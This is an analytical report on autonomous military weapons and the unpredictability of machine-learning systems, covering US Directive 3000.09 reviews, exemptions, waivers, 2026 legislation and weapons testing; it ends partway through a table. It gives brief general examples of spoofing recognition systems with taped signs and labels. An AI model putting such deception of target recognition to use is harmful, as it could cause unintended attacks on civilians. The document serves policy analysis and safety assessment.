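# Limits on autonomy and unpredictability in military AI

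## Military autonomy and why unpredictable behaviour is a problem

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon or other military system to carry out tasks, from holding a course to finding and firing at a target, without a person directing each step. Armed forces have used and restricted such systems for decades. Officials approve weapons in stages, engineers test them, secrecy rules limit who knows the details, commanders set conditions on use, and soldiers tend to distrust equipment that surprises them. Machine learning, in which a program acquires its behaviour from examples, makes autonomous systems harder to use and restrict because users find it harder to foresee what such a program will do.

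Autonomy comes in degrees. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) describe it as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals. They distinguish it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. A sophisticated program may have no freedom to act at all, while a sea mine, though very simple, detonates without human involvement. Spazian and colleagues add that machines become more autonomous only because people choose to grant them more autonomy as the technology improves.

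### Three classes of weapon

States have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. The best-known categories are American, from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. No new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

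A **semi-autonomous weapon** is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A familiar example is the "fire and forget" homing missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft after the pilot selects the target and launches. Some missiles lock on only after launch, so crews use tactics and procedure to make it likely that the intended target is the only one in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. A target group must be discrete, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

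An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Many warships carry such a gun, like the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. In the Phalanx's automatic mode, radar tracks an incoming object, a computer compares the track with preset criteria, and the gun fires unless a sailor intervenes. A fast missile leaves only seconds to respond, which is too little time for a person to approve each burst.

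An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are formally a subset, though most of the public debate concerns unsupervised ones. Some loitering munitions are autonomous in this sense. They circle over an area until their sensors detect something that fits a target description, then dive on it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters this way, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. The article's more recent example is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets where radio control does not work, but the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a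 neutral source.

Writers on the subject often use "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for roughly these three arrangements.

The same hardware can belong to more than one class. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack. Just Security concludes that the makers and users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. This restraint is real, but a new order could remove it, perhaps without any change to the drone.

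Delays can also make it unclear whether a person selected the target. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Just Security uses this case to show that the published definitions leave open whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks, because the person selected a group that no longer exists.

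### Reliability, predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, starts from the common view that an AI system should do what its users expect and do it for intelligible reasons. The first demand is for predictability, which is whether users can foresee what a system will do in the conditions where they use it, and the second is for understandability, which is whether they can tell why it does it. People who worry about military AI often miss this distinction and use "unreliable", "unpredictable" and "a black box" interchangeably.

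Reliability is how often a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which is based on a structured survey of experts, distinguishes reliability from predictability by noting that a failure can itself be predictable.

Restrictions on where and when to use a weapon get most of their value from the predictability of its errors. Suppose two hypothetical target-recognition programs are each wrong once in 100 cases. One fails only in heavy rain, while the other's errors follow no known pattern. A commander can bring the first program's errors close to zero by not using it in bad weather. No such rule exists for the second, so the commander can only accept the error rate or not use the program at all.

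Understandability and predictability are separate properties. A program may label pictures of tanks correctly in every condition its makers have tried, while nobody can say which features of the picture it depends on. Within those conditions, it is predictable without being understandable. Conversely, the movement of a swarm of several hundred drones can be hard to foresee even when each drone follows a few rules that anyone can read. Knowing why a program works helps mainly when conditions change. Engineers who know that it depends on the outline of the turret can guess how camouflage netting will affect it, which they could not do from its test score alone.

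Spazian and colleagues stress that predictability and understandability have no universal measure and vary with the users' knowledge and the environment. A "predictable weapon" is therefore one whose behaviour its particular operators can foresee in a particular place. A weapon can also surprise the enemy without surprising its commander, as when a drone takes a random route to an approved target inside an area the commander has fixed. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, argues that autonomous weapons are unpredictable by design because they must stay ahead of the enemy, but this unpredictability becomes a problem when it extends to the weapon's own users.

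The user's greatest fear is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with software errors, jamming and decoys. It also states that minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. Some risk has to be accepted, because only a weapon that never fires carries none. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk, and people cannot estimate that risk well for an unpredictable system.

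*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and that a focus on predictability is unlikely to prevent awful outcomes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes nearly the opposite position and has recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. The narrow-range argument works well for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water, but less well for a munition searching a town. That reliability was measured under particular conditions, and the operator still has to know whether today's conditions are among them.

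### Why learned systems surprise their users

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules such as "fire at objects that approach faster than this speed on a collision course". Even if the rule is bad, an engineer can read it and work out what it implies for an untested case. To train a neural network to recognise tanks, engineers give it many labelled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The resulting program has no line defining a tank that an engineer could read. The difference is one of degree, because large hand-written programs also surprise people.

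This causes problems for anyone who must vouch for the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists several: tiny changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, there is typically no formal theory that guarantees behaviour, and testers cannot cover every condition. Researchers do try to explain how a network behaves, for instance by fitting a simpler, readable model to its outputs. Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025) notes that such models only approximate the original, and that some scholars dismiss the result as "ersatz understanding".

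Generative AI, the family of models that produce text or images, adds another difficulty because its outputs can vary even when the input stays the same. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, considers it highly unsuitable for weapons partly for this reason. Cummings also expects AI weapons in general to inherit the problems of self-driving cars, including latent failure modes, which are faults that stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes them. The analogy seems fair, and if anything it understates the problem, because weapons, unlike most cars, have to operate against an enemy.

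A popular but weaker explanation is that weapons may adapt on the battlefield in ways their designers never anticipated. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns of this and links it to "grokking", but in machine learning that word normally refers to a late, sudden improvement during training. A network does not learn in combat if its maker froze its internal numbers before delivery. A weapon that kept learning would be a harder case, but even a frozen program can surprise its users when its inputs change.

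Conditions do change in war, and Holland Michel followed the 2020 study with a report on this problem, *Known Unknowns*. According to UNIDIR's (2021) summary, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it, and a battlefield obstructs all of that. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the report with a hypothetical camera that was trained in the glare of a desert test range and misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. In a real case from October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm said to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. A single demonstration can't establish an error rate, but the company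 was using this footage to promote its product.

Enemies will also supply false inputs on purpose, a practice known as spoofing. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode sped up towards 85. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified it as an iPod. Popular Science gives the hypothetical military example of a bomb-clearing robot that passes over a bomb labelled "soccer ball". The sign and apple tricks are worrying because they were simple and the people who tried them had little at stake.

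Interactions are another source of unpredictability. A weapon combines sensors, software, radio links and controls, and it may operate among other autonomous systems, friendly or hostile. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions among these parts can create feedback loops and effects that no component would show alone, and that machine learning may make them more likely. Backup systems do not always help, because they can add complexity.

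Keeping a person in the loop offers only partial protection against unpredictable behaviour. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that when an opaque program merely identifies objects, a mistake has no effect until a human acts on it, whereas in an autonomous weapon the same mistake can become an attack. But the human may not be able to catch the mistake. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as almost empty of civilians, the soldiers who rely on that rating have no sign that it is faulty and perhaps no time to check. Autonomy therefore removes one chance to catch an error, but how useful that chance is depends on how much time and independent information the person has. Unpredictability is also a problem for semi-autonomous weapons and for software that only gives advice.

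Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for whole categories of failure, since those caused by fog, decoys and mislabelled objects are easy to foresee in general, but it fits a particular failure on a particular day. Evaluation can make particular failures more predictable, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) acknowledges even for language models, whose unpredictability it describes as possibly inherent. How much more predictable is partly a statistical question about rare events.

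### The claim that existing restraints are enough, and the case against it

One response to these problems is that armed forces already control them through secrecy, approval and military caution. On this view, the most dangerous systems are never built, or if they are built, officials refuse them, or if they are approved, commanders don't use them.

Secrecy, approval and caution each have advantages. Secrecy slows imitation and denies an enemy the details that would make deception easy. Marijan, who wants more transparency, concedes that too much openness could show attackers how to poison data or interfere with a system. Approval forces named officials to examine a weapon before it reaches the troops. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* records that some states consider their ordinary procedures for new weapons the right place to deal with autonomy. Caution may be the most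 reliable of the three because it rests on self-interest, as no commander wants a weapon that might attack friendly troops. The Altius is consistent with this, as is the reading in Just Security that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. However, the Pentagon has never said so directly, and the Congressional Research Service emphasises that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

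The argument is attractive because no filter has to be very good. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three lets through a tenth of the dangerous systems that reach it. If their mistakes are independent, one in 1,000 dangerous systems passes all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

The assumption that the filters are independent is weak, because the official who approves a weapon and the commander who decides whether to trust it rely largely on the same test results. If a failure never appeared in testing, neither has any reason to object, so systems that pass one filter wrongly will tend to pass the next. If the overlap were complete, the combined figure would be one in ten. Secrecy can increase the overlap, because classification keeps out external evaluators who might have tried different tests. On this view, the filters are good at stopping a visibly erratic weapon but poor at stopping one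 that works well until it meets a rare, untested situation.

The other objection is that people maintain the filters and can loosen them when they are in a hurry. The US counter-drone effort gave a small example in the autumn of 2026, when a spokesperson for the task force in charge said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). The following month, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo aimed at the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). This is better evidence of pressure than of danger, because faster approval need not be laxer and shooting down drones is among the less troubling uses of autonomy.

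In February and March 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Such pressure also makes the multiplication above less reliable, because the urgency that shortens a test programme is likely to also hurry the approving official and embolden the commander.

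## The approvals a US weapon needs before it may select its own targets

Under Directive 3000.09, a US weapon that will select its own targets needs approval from three top officials before it enters formal development, and from three again before the armed forces field it, unless it belongs to one of four exempt classes. These exemptions matter about as much as the reviews. The Department of Defense has published the full procedure, so anyone can check which weapons need a review.

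Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers must meet its rules on design, testing and training, whether or not senior officials review it. A few things fall outside the directive, such as cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines (including sea mines).

### Who signs and what they check

Three officials must approve the weapon at each of the two reviews. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, in the review before fielding.

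A working group supports the officials who give these approvals. It includes the Defense Department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and several branches of the Joint Staff, and every member must be a government employee or on active military duty. This restriction makes sense for secret programmes, but it leaves the group without an outside member who might propose a test that the department's own people did not think of.

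Formal development of a major programme begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product that it can manufacture. For a smaller programme, it begins after a preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build and fly an early prototype without senior approval. Fielding covers any weapon that the military makes available for operational use, even if officials still class it as a prototype, but not weapons in tests, exercises or experiments.

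The officials verify seven matters at each review. The two lists overlap without being identical.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time and place | The weapon will finish engagements within the limits its commander intends, or else stop or go back to the operator | No separate check |
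| Non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | No separate check |
| Failures and interference | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features in the design minimise failures | Those features are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
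| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have, and use, training on what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's AI ethics principles | The use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with them |
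| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Most of the differences arise because officials can examine only a design and plans before development, but can examine results before fielding. The fielding list has no separate entry for the limits on time and place or for the risk to non-targets, which is odd because tests could check both. This is probably not a real gap, since the directive's general policy already requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that every weapon keeps within its limits. But a hurried panel working down the fielding list could overlook both subjects.

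The requirements for monitoring and quick reprogramming bear most directly on unpredictability, since they make sense only if some bad behaviour will get through testing and appear in service. The directive evidently, and rightly, allows for this, although monitoring can help only after the weapon has started to misbehave.

None of these checks sets a numerical threshold. Testing must reach a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and failures must be acceptably rare. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so other documents may contain figures. Under the published rules, though, reviewers decide whether they are confident enough, and two careful panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

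### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Both reviews begin with whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A person therefore need not approve each shot, though news reports often describe the phrase as a requirement for human control. A US government white paper from August 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of fighting.

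Suppose a commander learns that enemy radar vehicles are hiding in an uninhabited valley. She sends a loitering munition there for 40 minutes, limits the area it may search, and knows from training which objects it tends to mistake for a radar. The munition picks a vehicle and attacks it. Nobody approved that attack, but the commander may well have exercised appropriate judgment. She probably would not have if she had sent the same munition with the same settings over a busy town.

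The example also shows how much the standard depends on predictability. When all human judgment comes before launch, it is only as good as the commander's forecast of what the weapon will do afterwards. If the commander can't make that forecast, the decision to launch is closer to a gamble than to a judgment about a target.

There is a good argument for the flexible wording. The directive has to cover both loitering munitions and a warship's last-ditch gun, which would be nearly useless against fast missiles if a person had to approve every shot. But it is hard for a weapon to fail an undefined standard. Arms Control Today notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, so its practical meaning depends on which officials review the weapon.

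A proposed alternative sounds stricter but is also flexible. In July 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as ensuring that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The bill would subject intentionally lethal uses of such weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone might be enough, and a sailor watching an automatic gun arguably provides that. The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, which looks like a firmer constraint.

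### Which weapons skip the senior review

Four classes of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) and defend an occupied base, ship, aircraft or vehicle against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel and defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels;
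- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, purchasing and legal review. The department's purchasing rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

The exemptions for defensive weapons are fairly easy to justify, because a person monitors the weapon, the target is an object, and the operator usually knows what should be in the area. But the restriction to materiel protects people less than it seems to, since a crewed aircraft is presumably materiel too. An exempt air-defence weapon that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile can kill the pilot without targeting a person.

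The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to assess because it depends on intention. A weapon that is physically able to choose its own targets can qualify if the department intends to use it only against targets that an operator has picked. The Altius drone shows how small the difference between an exempt and a non-exempt weapon can be. The directive offers some protection against a field commander switching such a weapon to the mode in which it chooses its own targets. It requires the heads of the combatant commands, who run US military operations, to ensure that nobody employs or modifies a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval. Switching modes without that approval would breach policy, though the weapon may have nothing built in to prevent it.

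### One piece of software, three answers

The directive includes a four-question flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. A weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process instead if an earlier senior approval covers it or if it is only for semi-autonomous use. The same applies to a supervised weapon that fires at equipment to defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks, or to defend uncrewed vehicles. A weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is also exempt.

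A hypothetical gun guards a desert base against attack drones. Its software recognises drones in camera images, and the gun fires unless the operator stops it. No earlier approval covers the gun, and it isn't semi-autonomous, but it is exempt because it meets every part of the description in the second question. The programme office records the reason and continues its work. If the army also wanted the gun to fire at people rushing the fence, the exemption would no longer apply.

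Engineers then retrain the same recognition software on military trucks and put it on an armed drone. The drone patrols an area and attacks any truck it recognises, without further action by an operator. Now the answer to all four questions is no, and the weapon needs both senior reviews. The change in use triggers the reviews, even though the software might be just as accurate as it was on the gun. This seems right, because the gun could make mistakes only in a patch of sky that its operator knew well, while the drone may meet civilian trucks where no radio link exists to call it off. If an operator instead selected each truck from the drone's video, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt from both reviews.

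Suppose the officials approve the drone, and a year later the service retrains it to hunt mobile rocket launchers. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures are large enough to put it outside what the officials approved. Launchers are a new target set, so the retrained drone must go through both reviews again.

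A harder case would be a truck-hunting drone that engineers have retrained on thousands of new pictures because the enemy now covers its trucks with netting. The drone's purpose is unchanged, but the network's internal numbers are all slightly different and the enemy's countermeasures have changed somewhat. The directive requires a new review only when the differences are substantial, and it does not define "substantially". People in the service that wants the update would probably make the initial decision, and the service can ask the working group for advice on whether the drone needs review. Engineers would have to retest the drone in any case, to check that the change had not degraded critical safety features.

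This line is especially hard to apply to learned systems, because a small change in training data can alter a network's behaviour in situations nobody considered. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to how much the weapon's behaviour will change. A cautious reading would send the under secretaries more updates than they could review, while a looser one would let the weapon's behaviour gradually depart from what they approved.

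### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, and the directive does not require the other three to agree. It does not define urgent need or set an end date for waivers.

The waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. It does not appear to remove testing or legal review, which separate provisions require for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. If the truck-hunting drone received a waiver, it should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, but no panel would have the authority to find the testing insufficient.

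It is reasonable to allow some waivers in emergencies. If a new kind of attack were killing troops every day, a months-long approval could lead to more deaths than a rushed weapon would. But a weapon is also most likely to meet untested conditions in a sudden emergency, so officials may be most tempted to waive the review in roughly the cases where it would be most useful. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver, which at least makes it harder to issue one in secret.

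### The legal review and the pressure for speed

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon also needs a legal review, including the classes exempt from senior review, and so do modifications to these weapons. The service or agency acquiring the weapon is responsible for the legal review, and coordinates with the department's General Counsel when the weapon also needs senior approval. Lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Two of that law's main requirements are distinction, which means directing attacks at military targets and not civilians, and proportionality, which rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

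The review covers the weapon and its intended use. It cannot establish that a particular attack will be lawful, because that depends on who is nearby at the time. The people who authorise or operate the weapon remain responsible for using it lawfully.

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can more or less assume that the bullet goes where the soldier points it. But to judge whether the truck-hunting drone can distinguish a military truck from a civilian one, the lawyer has to rely on the engineers' test results. If the tests never included a civilian truck with a green tarpaulin, the legal opinion won't cover that case either. The legal review is therefore less independent than it looks on an organisation chart, for the same reason that the approving official and the commander tend to share each other's mistakes.

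In 2026 the administration pressed for faster approvals generally. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI, and ordered officials to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also promised "rigorous oversight", and the memorandum does not mention legal reviews of weapons. The counter-drone memo that Vincent reported in November may have little to do with the senior review, because many counter-drone weapons, like the gun at the desert base, would be exempt from that review, though they still need legal review.

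The best argument for faster approval is that a weapon's software may need frequent updates. If an enemy changes its camouflage or radio frequencies every few weeks, a weapon whose updates each wait months for approval will usually be out of date, and soldiers may then use something worse. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, raised a related worry in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the challenge would be to loosen restrictions in good time as the technology improves. Bender was talking about planning tools and favours legislative oversight of them, but his concern also applies to weapons.

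Whether faster reviews are worse depends on how officials save the time. They could approve a range of changes in advance, such as new pictures of the same vehicles in the same region, and send only larger changes back to the lawyers. That would save months and lose little. Shortening the tests would also save months, but the lawyer would then sign an opinion on a weapon whose behaviour was less well known. Public accounts of the 2026 push mostly cover how long approvals take, which is not enough for outsiders to judge the push's effect on safety.

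### What the review has done so far

In 2019, seven years after the directive first came out, the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review. No official appears to have given a public count for any later year. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has since ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so its defence committees may know more than the public.

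One explanation for the zero is deterrence. A programme manager who faced two rounds of three signatures might well have chosen a design that left target selection to an operator. The review requirement would then have reduced autonomy even though no review took place. The 2023 revision offers some indirect support. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with additions including the flowchart, the working group and the ethics principles, and advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new version was helpful to developers and imposed no major new limits. Officials would have had less reason to write such a guide if the old text had not deterred anyone.

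A less flattering explanation is avoidance, in which the service buys a weapon that can select its own targets but declares that it will use the weapon only in semi-autonomous mode. From the outside, this looks the same as deterrence, because in both cases the official description of the weapon includes an operator. The difference is whether the weapon could select targets without the operator, and neither manufacturers nor the Pentagon routinely publish this. An audit of which "semi-autonomous" weapons contain a dormant autonomous mode would do more to settle the matter than further policy statements.

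The directive's narrow scope probably explains most of the count of zero in 2019, with deterrence or avoidance explaining some of the rest. Homing missiles, automatic guns on ships, base defences and mines made up much of the weapon autonomy that the US military was known to use that year, and all of them are either exempt or outside the directive. This is the simplest explanation, and anyone can check it against the text without guessing at motives. It should become less adequate over time, because the exemptions don't cover cheap drones that hunt vehicles on their own, so the 2019 count is weak evidence about 2026.

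If the figure was right, no weapon entered the senior review in its first seven years, so the review cannot have delayed one by taking too long. At most, it discouraged people from proposing one. There was also no way to estimate how good the review's judgment was, because nobody had seen a panel refuse a dangerous weapon or approve one that later failed. People who cite the review as evidence that existing restraints are enough are relying on a sensible design without a public track record.

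### The revision that the White House ordered

The June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update the directive. On July 24, Just Security still described the update as pending. No revised text appears to be public three months after the deadline, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed.

The Pentagon may be late. Or it may have finished a revision without publishing it, although it published the 2023 version and must by law tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days. The memorandum separately calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the new policy on military AI may never become public, even if the Pentagon publishes a new directive.

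The order gives only a rough idea of what a revision would contain. The White House wants the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and to fit the memorandum's general policy. It also wants officials to review the directive every year. The general policy tells officials both to remove barriers to deployment and to assure that military AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so someone drafting the new directive could cite the memorandum as grounds for dropping one of the two reviews or for adding another test. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to supervision than to approval of each attack, so a rule that a person must approve every shot would be surprising.

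Yearly revision is attractive because the technology changes so quickly, but it also means that the conditions for approval could become stricter or looser between a weapon's two reviews.

### Plans to put the reviews into law

The directive is a department policy. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive the review in an emergency, also signed the directive's latest version in 2023. Some members of Congress have tried to write the review into law so that it would be harder to remove.

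On June 8, 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy. The Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's draft would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing, which would be done by a test office facing deep budget cuts. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

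The committee also tried to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop, have fail-safes that permit manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. These requirements are much easier to check than whether human judgment is "appropriate". They don't require a human to approve each shot, and the same plan would have the department "maximize uses" of the technology, so the framework is meant for using autonomous weapons rather than avoiding them. Some of the requirements may be difficult to meet for a drone designed to work where the enemy jams all radio links, because it can't send monitoring data during its attack. How strictly the Pentagon would have to interpret the requirements is likely to matter more than the wording about judgment.

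The Coons–Reed bill, in the text posted by the U.S. Senate (2026), requires the first review before prototyping or formal development. The directive mentions only formal development, so engineers who can now build an early prototype without senior approval would need it under the bill. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would conduct this review, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree. The earlier review would catch a bad idea before the department had spent much on it, but the official in charge of promoting new technology could approve a weapon without anyone else's agreement. The bill also covers some AI capabilities that are not weapons, including those whose failure would severely affect a mission.

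The committee also took substantial portions from another bill. In the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly proposed a senior-level review before fielding, regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand, and a way for operators to report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. The reporting channel would capture what soldiers learn about a weapon after they receive it, which the directive's two reviews mostly miss.

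The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead have directed the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to also cover AI software for planning operations and recommending targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

The House committee released the final text of the defence bill on December 8, 2026, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the headings on procurement and on research and testing include standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, but none mentions a senior review of autonomous weapons.

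This is weak evidence that the Senate plan failed, because the committee's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has no such heading in its procurement and research sections, even though the committee had included the framework. If the plan survived, it is probably further back in the December text, so it is unclear whether the final bill would put the reviews into law. Both chambers still had to pass the December text, and the president had to sign it. Without a statute, the Pentagon can narrow or abolish the senior review by issuing a new directive and telling Congress within 30 days.

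## How testing finds and limits unpredictable behaviour

The senior reviews and the legal review depend on test results, so they can be no better than the tests. Testing is good at finding failures that happen often, or that happen under conditions the testers thought to try. It is much worse at showing that a weapon has no rare failures, and systems built with machine learning are especially likely to have some that nobody predicted. Since 2025 the Pentagon has made cuts to the office that independently oversees its weapons tests.

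### From checking the code to simulated combat

Engineers start with verification, which means checking that the hardware and software meet their specification. If the specification for the truck-hunting drone prohibits firing outside a set area, they check that the code enforces this. They also do validation, which means checking that a drone that meets the specification can do the job, because the specification may be wrong.

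In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the programme office fly the drone on a range, measure how well it recognises trucks and fix what breaks. They usually control the conditions tightly so they can tell what caused a failure. Operational testing gives up some of that control for realism. Ordinary soldiers use the drone on a typical mission, while a simulated enemy jams its radio, hides the trucks and puts out decoys. For major programmes, a Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office), approves the operational test plans and judges the results.

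Testing continues after the weapon enters service because its software will change. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires these later tests regardless of the weapon's purchasing route or whether DOT&E oversees it.

The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unexpected behaviour that arises when parts interact. For example, two drones might each have sensible rules for avoiding other aircraft and approaching the nearest truck, yet push each other out of their assigned areas. Nobody can write a specific test for something they have not anticipated, but testers can run the complete system in many different conditions, record as much as possible and investigate whatever they can't explain. The directive does not define how much of this is enough.

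Its rules for software changes are more concrete. They rely on the idea of an operating state, which is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. A simple one for the truck-hunting drone might look like this:

| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
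| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

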